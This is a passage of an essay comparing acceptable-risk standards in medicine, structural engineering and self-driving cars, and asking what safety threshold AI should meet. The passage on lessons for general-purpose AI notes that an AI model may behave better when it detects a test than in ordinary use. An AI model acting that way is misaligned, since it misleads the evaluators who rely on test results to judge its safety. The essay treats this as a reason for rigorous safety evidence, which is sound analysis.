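Zero risk appeals to people for more than these practical advantages. W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, asked consumers how much more they would pay for safer household chemicals. For an insecticide that caused 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 child poisonings per 10,000 bottles, parents would pay $2.38 extra per bottle to cut both figures to 5, and $8.09 extra to cut them to zero. Preventing the last 5 poisonings of each kind was therefore worth $5.71 to them, more than twice as much as preventing the first 10.

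Psychologists call this preference zero-risk bias. Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther (1993) tested it in *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* with two contaminated sites, one causing eight cancers a year and the other four. Respondents ranked three clean-up plans. Two prevented six cancers a year. The third prevented only five but eliminated cancers at the less harmful site, and 42% ranked it above at least one of the other two.

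The word "bias" fits the second experiment better than the first. A parent who buys a harmless insecticide can stop worrying about where to keep it, and that relief may be worth a few dollars. In the clean-up problem, choosing the option that leaves one site clean results in one extra cancer case every year.

People also care about whether they chose a risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated acceptable risk from the risks that Americans already lived with, a method known as revealed preference. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money value of each activity's benefits. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity supply.

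Starr's method assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with, but they may have had no say in them. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly. In Oregon, 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power and bicycles. They judged many current risks too high, which undermines Starr's assumption. They did tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar ones and ones they felt able to control. The group was small and unrepresentative, so its answers are better evidence of which features of a risk matter than of how much risk a whole country would accept.

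### How much safer a machine has to be

A self-driving car takes control away from the driver and exposes pedestrians to a new technology without their consent, both of which should make people stricter about its safety. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin what rates of traffic deaths they would accept from human-driven and self-driving cars. To be equally acceptable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe, which means causing 75–80% fewer deaths than human-driven cars.

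In three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that many people wouldn't switch to a self-driving car unless it was far safer than the average driver. One reason was a general distrust of algorithms, and the other was that most people think they drive better than average. Some of them are right, since drunk and reckless drivers cause a disproportionate share of crashes. A sober, careful driver who switches to a car of average safety takes on more risk. A regulator who counts everyone's deaths doesn't have that reason to demand better-than-average safety.

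Recent polls on AI show wide support for safety rules, but they don't show what failure rate people would tolerate. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Gallup found that 97% wanted AI safety and security to be subject to rules, while only 2% fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

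The closest thing to a public demand for zero risk comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. "Proven safe" could mean a one-in-a-million risk or none at all, and people might answer differently if told which. By the institute's analysis, almost three-quarters of respondents backed slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause, so many apparently supported both. The poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

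Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that their wording changed the answers. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle option, 37% took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. But in all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. These polls are good evidence that the public is wary, but they give very little support for any particular threshold.

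### Bias or a reasonable demand

In a March 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), most Americans said they would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI were proven more accurate. A computer scientist commenting for the pollster took this as a sign of distrust. The preference may also be sensible, because if the radiologist and the AI miss different tumours, they can find more together than either would alone. It is a mistake only if the radiologist too often overrules the AI when it is right.

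Shared faults are a better reason than distrust for holding a machine to a stricter standard. A thousand physicians have different blind spots, while a thousand copies of one AI all have the same ones. Suppose the physicians' errors kill about 100 patients a year, and the AI has a 1% chance each year of a fault that kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the AI would most likely run for decades without a death, and we would learn almost nothing about the fault from that clean record. People who ask for a wider margin in such a case may be responding reasonably to the weakness of the evidence. However, once engineers find a shared fault, they can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with physicians.

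Consent is another reason for a stricter threshold, especially for pedestrians and others who get little of the benefit. Accountability is a weaker one. An injured person can sue a careless driver, but after a crash with a self-driving car may not know whether to blame the owner, the manufacturer or the company that wrote the software. Legislators can fix that by deciding who is liable, whereas a lower crash rate would still leave the remaining victims with no one to hold responsible.

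Waiting for a safety margin as wide as the one Liu and colleagues found can also lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city, and self-driving cars would kill 50. If officials wait for cars that would kill only 20, up to 50 more people die each year they wait. Doubt about whether self-driving cars would kill only 50 could justify a short trial, but once good evidence has settled that, officials would need another reason for the delay, strong enough to justify those deaths.

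## Medicine: controlled trials followed by surveillance

Drug regulators must weigh the benefit of better evidence against the harm of delay every time a company applies to sell a new medicine. They demand strong evidence that the drug works, accept some ignorance about its rare side effects, and monitor for them after approval.

In the United States, a company usually tries a new drug first on 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose (phase 1), then on up to a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works (phase 2). Phase 3 trials typically involve 300 to 3,000 patients. Researchers randomly assign each patient to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that any difference between the two groups' results is due to the treatment or chance. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting.

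Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA's reviewers must also judge that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who will take the drug. This standard limits residual risk without setting a fixed number. The FDA may approve a cancer drug that damages the nerves, but it would not approve a headache pill that did the same.

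### One trial or two

A useless drug can do well in a trial by luck. By convention, a trial succeeds only if a useless drug would match its result less than 2.5% of the time, so about one useless drug in 40 will pass. If the FDA requires two successful trials and luck is the only source of error, about one in 1,600 will pass both (0.025 × 0.025).

The importance of the second trial depends on how many useless drugs reach phase 3. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial has an 80% chance (a common target) of detecting a drug that works.

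| Drugs that work | Successful trials required | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 12.5 | 400 | 3% |
| 500 | Two | 0.3 | 320 | 0.1% |
| 100 | One | 22.5 | 80 | 22% |
| 100 | Two | 0.6 | 64 | 0.9% |

One trial screens drugs reasonably well if half of them work, but if only a tenth work, more than a fifth of the approved drugs would be useless. A second trial would remove nearly all of the useless drugs, but it would also reject a fifth of the working drugs that passed the first, unless the companies pay for larger trials.

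The FDA traditionally relied on two trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, the head of its biologics centre, announced that one would be the new default, provided the company also has confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from a related disease. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that two trials made sense when companies tested substances without knowing much about what they did in the body. They think modern drugs belong in the table's upper rows. A pivotal trial may take years, and they estimate that it costs $30 million to $150 million.

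They also point out that a second trial helps little if it has the same flaw as the first. If both compare the new drug with an outdated treatment, both can make it look better than it is, and multiplying their error rates no longer gives the true chance that both are wrong. The FDA may still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear, or when a trial has some weakness or measures only a short-term or stand-in outcome, such as a blood count.

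The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that the law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals since 2017 have most often relied on one supporting study. Former senior FDA officials quoted by Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In December, companies were still planning around it, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

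Prasad and Makary don't give an error rate for the confirmatory evidence. To match the old error rate of one in 1,600, that evidence would have to support a useless drug no more than one time in 40. Evidence about mechanisms probably supports useless drugs much more often than that, because most drugs that fail in phase 3 had a plausible mechanism and promising early results too.

### A different threshold for each disease

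The 2.5% convention applies to drugs for fatal cancers and mild rashes alike. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, say that the convention came from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where rejecting a good batch does far less harm than rejecting an effective drug that dying patients need.

One method calculates what the figure should be if the aim is to minimise the expected harm to patients. It starts with the probability that a drug works, then adds up the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects, rejecting a good one, and giving people an inferior treatment during the trial. It then finds the pass mark and trial size that minimise the total. This applies the earlier comparison of B and L to the design of a trial.

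The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) put the best threshold at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no effective treatment. The threshold was this high because these patients lose much more by missing a good drug than by taking a bad one, and it would let through about one useless drug in four. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2–1.5%, stricter than the convention. The 2015 version gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

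The ranking of diseases is more dependable than the percentages. The model assumes that every useless drug has side effects, which lowers the thresholds. It leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs, and the chance that approving a bad drug would make a better one harder to test. Including these would lower the thresholds further.

The FDA makes allowances for deadly diseases mostly through four programmes that offer quicker reviews or accept stand-in outcomes. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the programmes' published descriptions about relaxing the 2.5% significance threshold.

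### Harms that appear after approval

A trial large enough to show that a drug works is usually too small to find its rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the trial rules out only rates above about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of causing no deaths in that trial, but would kill about 100 of its first million users. In a single trial with 1,500 patients on the drug, the limit would be one in 500. The FDA's new default therefore makes monitoring after approval more important, and Prasad and Makary say the agency is also expanding its data collection.

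Surveillance after approval often finds new safety problems. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or a safety announcement. For those drugs, the first problem came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Problems were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants for serious diseases based on stand-in measures of benefit.

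Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), extended the count to 560 drugs approved up to 2019 and found that the FDA had taken safety action on 130 of them (23.2%). Many of the newer drugs had been on sale for less time, so the lower figure doesn't show that drugs have become safer. A 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs and order further studies. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 after that law.

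Counts like these depend on what the researchers include. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but 33 of those 36 had new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label. Downing and colleagues didn't count such entries.

After most of these discoveries, the drug stayed on the market but doctors used it differently. Only three of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals. This suggests that the original approvals were mostly sound, although patients had typically been taking the drugs for years before anyone warned them.

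### RotaShield and its successors

RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In earlier trials, five of the 10,054 infants given RotaShield or similar vaccines developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. One of the 4,633 infants given a placebo also developed it. The rates were 5.0 and 2.2 per 10,000, but with only six cases, chance could easily explain the difference. The manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

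By July 1999, a national reporting system had received reports of 15 cases of intussusception in vaccinated infants, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published by the CDC, the US public health agency. Eight infants needed surgery to unfold the bowel and one needed part of it removed, but all recovered. The reports alone proved very little. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone, and the system had recorded only 11 cases within a week of a dose. But doctors didn't have to report cases, so the true number could have been much higher.

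The CDC therefore turned to records that didn't depend on doctors' reports. At the health provider Kaiser Permanente in northern California, infants vaccinated in the past week had 5.7 times the usual risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. Figures from Minnesota suggested a similar rate. Neither dataset was conclusive, but in July the CDC advised parents and doctors to postpone vaccination until November. Postponing would do little harm, because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before then.

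Two larger investigations confirmed the danger. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that the risk rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose, adding one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before it was licensed. At the rate the CDC found, there would have been about one extra case among them.

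RotaShield's benefit in the United States was modest, because rotavirus killed about 20 children a year there and doctors thought that giving fluids by mouth could prevent most severe complications. Worldwide, rotavirus killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year, or roughly one in every 200 born. In a country with that death rate, a vaccine that prevented even a tenth of those deaths would have saved at least two children for every one it gave a bowel obstruction. The same evidence of harm could therefore have justified withdrawing RotaShield in the United States while using it in a country such as Malawi.

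Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to look for a harm this rare before approval. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries and gave half of them a placebo. An independent board compared the two groups as cases came in and could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccinated group had significantly more. To pass, the completed trial also had to show, with 95% confidence, that the vaccine raised the risk no more than tenfold. This test was stricter than the tenfold limit suggests, because with the roughly eight cases the planners expected, the vaccine would pass only if no more than four were in its group. If the first 60,000 infants didn't settle the question, Merck could add 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000.

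Before starting, the planners simulated the trial thousands of times. A harmless vaccine passed in 94% of the simulations, and a vaccine as risky as RotaShield triggered an early stop in 85–91% of them. Vesikari, Matson and colleagues (2006) reported in *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* that 12 vaccinated infants and 15 in the placebo group developed intussusception within a year in the real trial. A rival vaccine, Rotarix, also showed no significant risk in a trial of more than 60,000 infants.

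Both vaccines turned out to cause intussusception anyway. Glass and Parashar, in *Rotavirus Vaccines* (2014), put the risk at about one to five cases per 100,000 infants, and noted that establishing it in the United States took more than seven years. The trials could not have detected an increase smaller than about one in 10,000, according to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*. This time policymakers kept the vaccines. The risk was lower than RotaShield's, and by then they also had years of data on the benefit. For each year's American births, vaccination prevented an estimated 53,000 hospital stays and 170,000 emergency visits, and caused between 45 and 213 cases of intussusception.

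### MASAI, a randomised trial of AI

Researchers have tested a few AI systems in trials on this scale. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other.

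The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The researchers decided in advance that the AI-supported method would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of standard reading. This is a "non-inferiority" trial, a statistical version of the "at least as good" rule (GAMAB) with a stated margin.

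Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect of the AI could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about three more women with interval cancers in every 10,000. That is within the margin, so the AI passed, but the trial didn't prove that it reduces interval cancers. The range is wide because the comparison depended on only about 175 interval cancers, even with more than 100,000 women in the trial.

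In the trial's other results, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial didn't measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may be of that kind.

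### Clearance by similarity

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market without a trial like this. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Manufacturers of software that reads scans often support the claim of equivalence by testing the software on stored images for which doctors already know the diagnosis.

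This is reasonable for a small change to a well-understood device. Repeating a 100,000-woman trial for every new mammography program would be expensive and would keep useful ones off the market for years. But the evidence can become thin, because a predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on back to one that nobody tested in a controlled trial. Ziosi and colleagues have a similar worry about AI developers who compare each model only with the last one.

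Stored images also can't show what doctors will do with the software's output. A device without a suitable predicate has to meet a higher standard. Sánchez describes a trial of software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist. The software had to meet accuracy targets, set in advance with the FDA, on 900 people with diabetes. Once such a device is on sale, however, a competitor can use it as a predicate.

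Outside checks can find large gaps between a developer's claims and a device's performance. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when independent researchers tested it. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

### What general-purpose AI can borrow

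Developers of general-purpose AI could use much of this method. They can state the outcome and the pass mark before a test, compare people who have the AI with people who don't, and widen access in stages. They should test the people and the AI together, because good answers from the AI don't guarantee good decisions by its users. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

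Monitoring should cover the users too. In one before-and-after study, doctors who had got used to AI help during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain the drop, but nobody could have looked for such a drop until the doctors had begun to rely on the AI.

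A drug, however, remains the same substance after approval, while AI software can change. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and the developer has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on past mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Although the new version looks like an improvement, a clinic that installs it will send a different set of women to a second radiologist, and MASAI's results apply only to screening with version 1.7. General-purpose models change more often and more substantially, and people use them for thousands of tasks, whereas a drug has a handful of approved uses.

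Researchers keep patients and doctors from knowing who gets the placebo because their expectations affect the results, but the drug itself acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. An AI model that detects a test may behave better during it than in use, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

Monitoring after release also works only for harms that people can notice, count and compare with a normal rate. The CDC knew how often intussusception occurs in unvaccinated infants and roughly how many doses of RotaShield doctors had given. For most harms from general-purpose AI, nobody has either number. The first 15 infants reported to have intussusception after vaccination all recovered, which gave the CDC time to act before the harm grew. If an AI system's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, the evidence of its safety has to come before release.

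## Structural engineering: calculated probabilities of collapse

A building's first serious failure may kill everyone inside, so engineers need evidence that it is safe before people move in. They calculate the chance of failure from measurements of materials, weather and building use, because they can't test thousands of copies of a building and count the failures, as drug companies can with a drug. Building codes then turn an accepted chance of failure into rules that designers can follow without calculating probabilities.

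### Load, strength and the reliability index

The load on a beam is the force it has to carry, from the weight of the building, its occupants and furniture, and snow or wind. The beam's strength is the largest load it can carry. Both vary, because no two batches of steel are identical and nobody knows how much snow will fall. The beam fails if the load exceeds the strength, so engineers study the margin, which is the strength minus the load. The reliability index, β, is the average margin divided by the margin's standard deviation.

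Suppose that beams of a certain design can carry 300 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The heaviest load such a beam meets in 50 years averages 160, with a standard deviation of 20. The average margin is 140. If strength and load vary independently, the margin's standard deviation is the square root of 30² + 20², or about 36. This gives:

β = 140/36 ≈ 3.9

The average beam is therefore 3.9 standard deviations from failure. If strength and load are both normally distributed, about 5 beams in 100,000 will fail within the 50 years.

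The European standard for structural design, published in Britain as BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), recommends a minimum β of 3.8 over 50 years for homes and offices. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000, so the beam in the example meets the target. The standard recommends a higher β and a more independent design check where failure would do more harm.

| Consequences of failure | Examples | Minimum β over 50 years | Chance of failure | Who checks the design |
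|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, storage barns | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 | The designer |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | Another person, under the firm's procedures |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 | A separate organisation |

In the United States, the targets in ASCE 7-22, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers, also depend on how the structure would fail. The yearly figures below come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), converted here from logarithms. They exclude earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events.

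| Type of building | Gradual, contained failure | Sudden or spreading failure | Sudden and spreading failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage sheds | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Homes, most businesses | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Schools, large halls | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Hospitals, emergency services | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 10 million |

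A beam that sags before it breaks gives people time to leave or prop it up, while a brittle one may snap without warning. If a beam's failure also brings down the beams around it, many more people may die.

For an ordinary building, the American target of 1 in 33,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 670 over 50 years, about 20 times the European figure. European offices are probably not 20 times as safe. Ellingwood's *A Comparison of General Design and Load Requirements in Building Codes* reports that many beams and columns had a β of 2.5 to 3.0 over 50 years under existing codes in both North America and Western Europe. Much of the gap between the targets therefore seems to come from different assumptions in the calculations.

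### Safety factors

Few designers calculate β for each beam. The committee that writes a code calculates it for typical structures and converts the results into safety factors. Designers use these factors to increase the load and reduce the strength before comparing the two.

EN 1990 gives a simplified method for finding these factors. It puts the design load 0.7β standard deviations above the average load, and the design strength 0.8β standard deviations below the average strength. For the beam above and a target β of 3.8, the design load is 160 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 20 = 213, and the design strength is 300 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 30 = 209. The beam narrowly fails this check, even though its β of 3.9 is above the target, because the simplified method is slightly cautious here. The designer would need a beam about 1.5% stronger.

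The code then gives designers a nominal load and a nominal strength, with a factor for each. If the nominal load is the average load, 160, the load factor is 213/160, or 1.33. If the nominal strength is the level that 95% of beams exceed, about 251, the strength factor is 251/209, or 1.2. The designer only has to check that 251 divided by 1.2 is at least 160 times 1.33.

A single safety factor for a whole country can leave some places much less safe than others. American engineers used to take the snow load that a place exceeds about once in 50 years and multiply it by 1.6, a factor based on average conditions at eight locations. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) explains why this worked badly. Minneapolis and Baltimore have had similar record snow loads, but Minneapolis has a lot of snow in most winters, so its worst winters aren't far above its typical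 ones. Baltimore usually has little snow on the ground but occasionally has a very large amount.

The 2022 standard sets a separate snow load for each place to reach the same β everywhere. Baltimore's design snow load rose from 40 pounds per square foot (25 × 1.6) to 60. For two sample metal buildings there, the change raised the total cost by less than 1%.

### Where the targets came from

The American code writers set their factors by calibration, rather than by first asking how many collapses the public would accept. According to Ellingwood, they calculated β for structures that met existing, accepted codes, then chose factors that would give new structures about the same β. EN 1990 likewise attributes most of its safety factors to a "long experience of building tradition".

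Calibration is a form of the "at least as good" rule (GAMAB), and it has the same weakness as Starr's revealed preferences, because people may never have known about the risks they were living with. But it makes errors in the calculation less important. If the engineers' model overstates the strength of steel by 10%, it does so for both old and new buildings, so the new ones will still be about as safe as those that have stood for decades.

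The other method compares costs and benefits. Köhler (2025), in *Target Reliability II*, describes it as finding the design with the lowest total of construction cost and expected loss from failure. Suppose a collapse would cost $50 million, and each tenfold cut in the chance of collapse requires $10,000 of extra steel. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 prevents an expected loss of $45,000, so the extra steel is worth buying. The next tenfold cut prevents an expected loss of only $4,500, so the designer should stop. Köhler adds a minimum for human life: builders must also spend as much on preventing deaths as society is willing to pay elsewhere.

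The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of engineers, used cost-benefit analysis to set the targets in *Target Reliability*. The targets range from a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure a year, where failure does little harm and extra safety is expensive, to 1 in a million, where failure does severe harm and extra safety is cheap. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that European engineers are still debating the targets for the next version of their codes.

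### Calculated and actual failures

EN 1990 describes its failure probabilities as "notional" and warns that they may not match actual failure rates. One reason is that they depend on events too rare for anyone to have measured. Maguire and colleagues note that snow records cover well under 150 years, and often under 50, while the American target for ordinary buildings implies one failure in about 30,000 years. Engineers therefore have to assume the shape of the distribution beyond the records. EN 1990 uses normal distributions for variable loads for simplicity, but acknowledges that extreme-value distributions, which give more weight to very large loads, would be more appropriate. In the beam example, switching the load to a common extreme-value distribution with the same average and standard deviation raises the failure probability from 5 to about 45 in 100,000.

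The calculations can also overstate the danger, because they count failures that many buildings survive. STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* explains that most of the American targets concern the failure of a single member, such as a beam, and that the underlying calculations count a member as failed as soon as it begins to yield.

The largest gap comes from human error, which the calculations leave out. They assume the designer understood the forces, the builder followed the drawings and the steel was the right grade. Love (2011) cites a 1976 survey by Matousek and Schneider, which found that gross errors can cause 80–90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other structures. *Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017) draws on investigations of more than 400 collapses and cases of serious damage over four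 centuries. The usual cause was again gross human error, rather than an unlucky combination of the normal variations that designers allow for.

If the 80–90% figure is right, failures of all kinds are five to ten times as common as those from ordinary variation in load and strength. The figure may be too high, because investigators who look for a mistake after a collapse will often find one. We should also expect human error to cause a large share of failures if safety factors work, since they leave few failures of other kinds. But if human error causes most collapses, a better calculation of β can't prevent them. Halving the failures from ordinary variation would reduce the total by only 5–10%. Extra strength may absorb some mistakes, but a check by someone outside the firm can catch a mistake before anyone builds it. EN 1990 recommends such checks of both the design and the construction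 for its highest class.

### Citicorp Center

The best-known case of such a mistake is a 59-storey tower in Manhattan. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes how the tower's structural engineer, William LeMessurier, discovered in 1978, a year after it opened, that it might fall down. A church occupied one corner of the site, so LeMessurier had put the tower's four outer columns at the middle of its sides instead of at the corners. He had checked its diagonal braces only against winds that hit one face squarely, which was all the city's code required. After a student asked him about the columns, he checked diagonal winds and found that they increased the tension in half the braces by 40%.

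LeMessurier had recently learned that the builders had bolted the braces together instead of welding them. The bolts have to resist only the part of the wind's pull that the building's weight doesn't cancel. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises to 140, they carry 65, an increase of 160%. LeMessurier's New York office had not considered diagonal winds when it designed the bolts. It had also classified the braces as trusses, so a standard safety factor for columns didn't apply.

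LeMessurier estimated from wind-tunnel data and weather records that each year there was a 1-in-16 chance of a storm that would break the weakest joint and bring down the tower. A 410-ton concrete block on springs, which he had installed to reduce swaying, would lower the chance to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

One in sixteen is about 2,000 times the current American target for an ordinary building. LeMessurier told the bank and the city, and both agreed to immediate repairs. Welders worked at night from August to October, covering more than 200 joints with steel plates, while the tenants stayed in the building. Until the welders had made the tower safer, the bank relied on emergency generators for the block, weather forecasts four times a day and a plan to evacuate the neighbourhood. A hurricane approached on 1 September but turned out to sea. By then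 the most critical joints were strong enough for a 200-year storm, as long as the block was working. The tenants had no chance to object, because the bank's press release quoted the engineers as saying there was no danger, and the public learned the truth only 17 years later.

The estimate that caused the alarm may have been wrong. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, modelled a similar tower with modern wind-tunnel data and found that diagonal winds put 20–30% less stress on its braces and main columns than face-on winds did. They worked at NIST, the American measurement institute, and in its *Blown Away*, Duthinh concludes that if the real tower was safe in face-on winds, it didn't need the repairs.

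That "if" matters because bolts designed without the usual safety factor may have been too weak for face-on winds as well. The researchers also lacked the original wind-tunnel results, and they modeled the tower in open country, without Manhattan's other skyscrapers around it.

Repairing the tower was the right decision even if the alarm was false. If LeMessurier had thought there was a 90% chance he was mistaken, the remaining risk would still have been one in 160 a year, about 200 times the current target. The repairs cost between $4 million and a little over $8 million, for a tower that had cost $175 million.

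### Should AI meet the same targets?

Zamalloa-Chion collected the limits for buildings, aircraft, nuclear plants and other technologies to argue that engineers demand very high probabilities of safety even when far less than human survival is at stake. Yet many people, Zamalloa-Chion argues, seem comfortable with a higher chance of extinction from AI than any building code would allow for the collapse of one office block.

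If AI had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, each of us would have a 1% chance of dying from it that year. That is more than 300 times the chance ASCE 7-22 allows for the gradual failure of a beam in an ordinary home. Anyone who accepts the AI risk but wouldn't live in a house with the same chance of collapse needs to explain the difference. Bostrom would answer that superintelligence could save most of the people who will otherwise die of age and disease. Zamalloa-Chion replies that we face no looming threat that only superintelligence could remove.

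But the argument doesn't establish what target an AI system should meet. Building targets are strict partly because extra strength is cheap, as in Baltimore. Nobody knows what it would cost to make an AI system ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe, or how to tell whether the developers had succeeded. We also can't calibrate the target against experience, because there are no superhuman AI systems that people have lived with for decades and found safe enough.

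Engineers also know much more about how buildings fail than anyone knows about how AI models fail. They understand the physics of a loaded beam, they have tested the strength of steel many times, and the new American snow maps use measurements from nearly 8,000 places. Nobody has identified quantities like load and strength whose difference determines whether an AI model will pursue an aim its developers didn't intend, so there is no β to calculate. People who attack AI systems also change their methods when developers add safeguards, a problem engineers don't face when they design a roof to hold snow.

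Buildings are numerous, and their failures are mostly local and independent. Maguire and colleagues explain the American target by imagining 10,000 communities, about one of which would have a failure from snow every three years. Engineers can study each failure and correct the code before many more occur. An earthquake or hurricane can damage thousands of buildings at once, but even then the rest of the country can help and learn from the damage. Copies of an AI model share the same faults, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to correct them.

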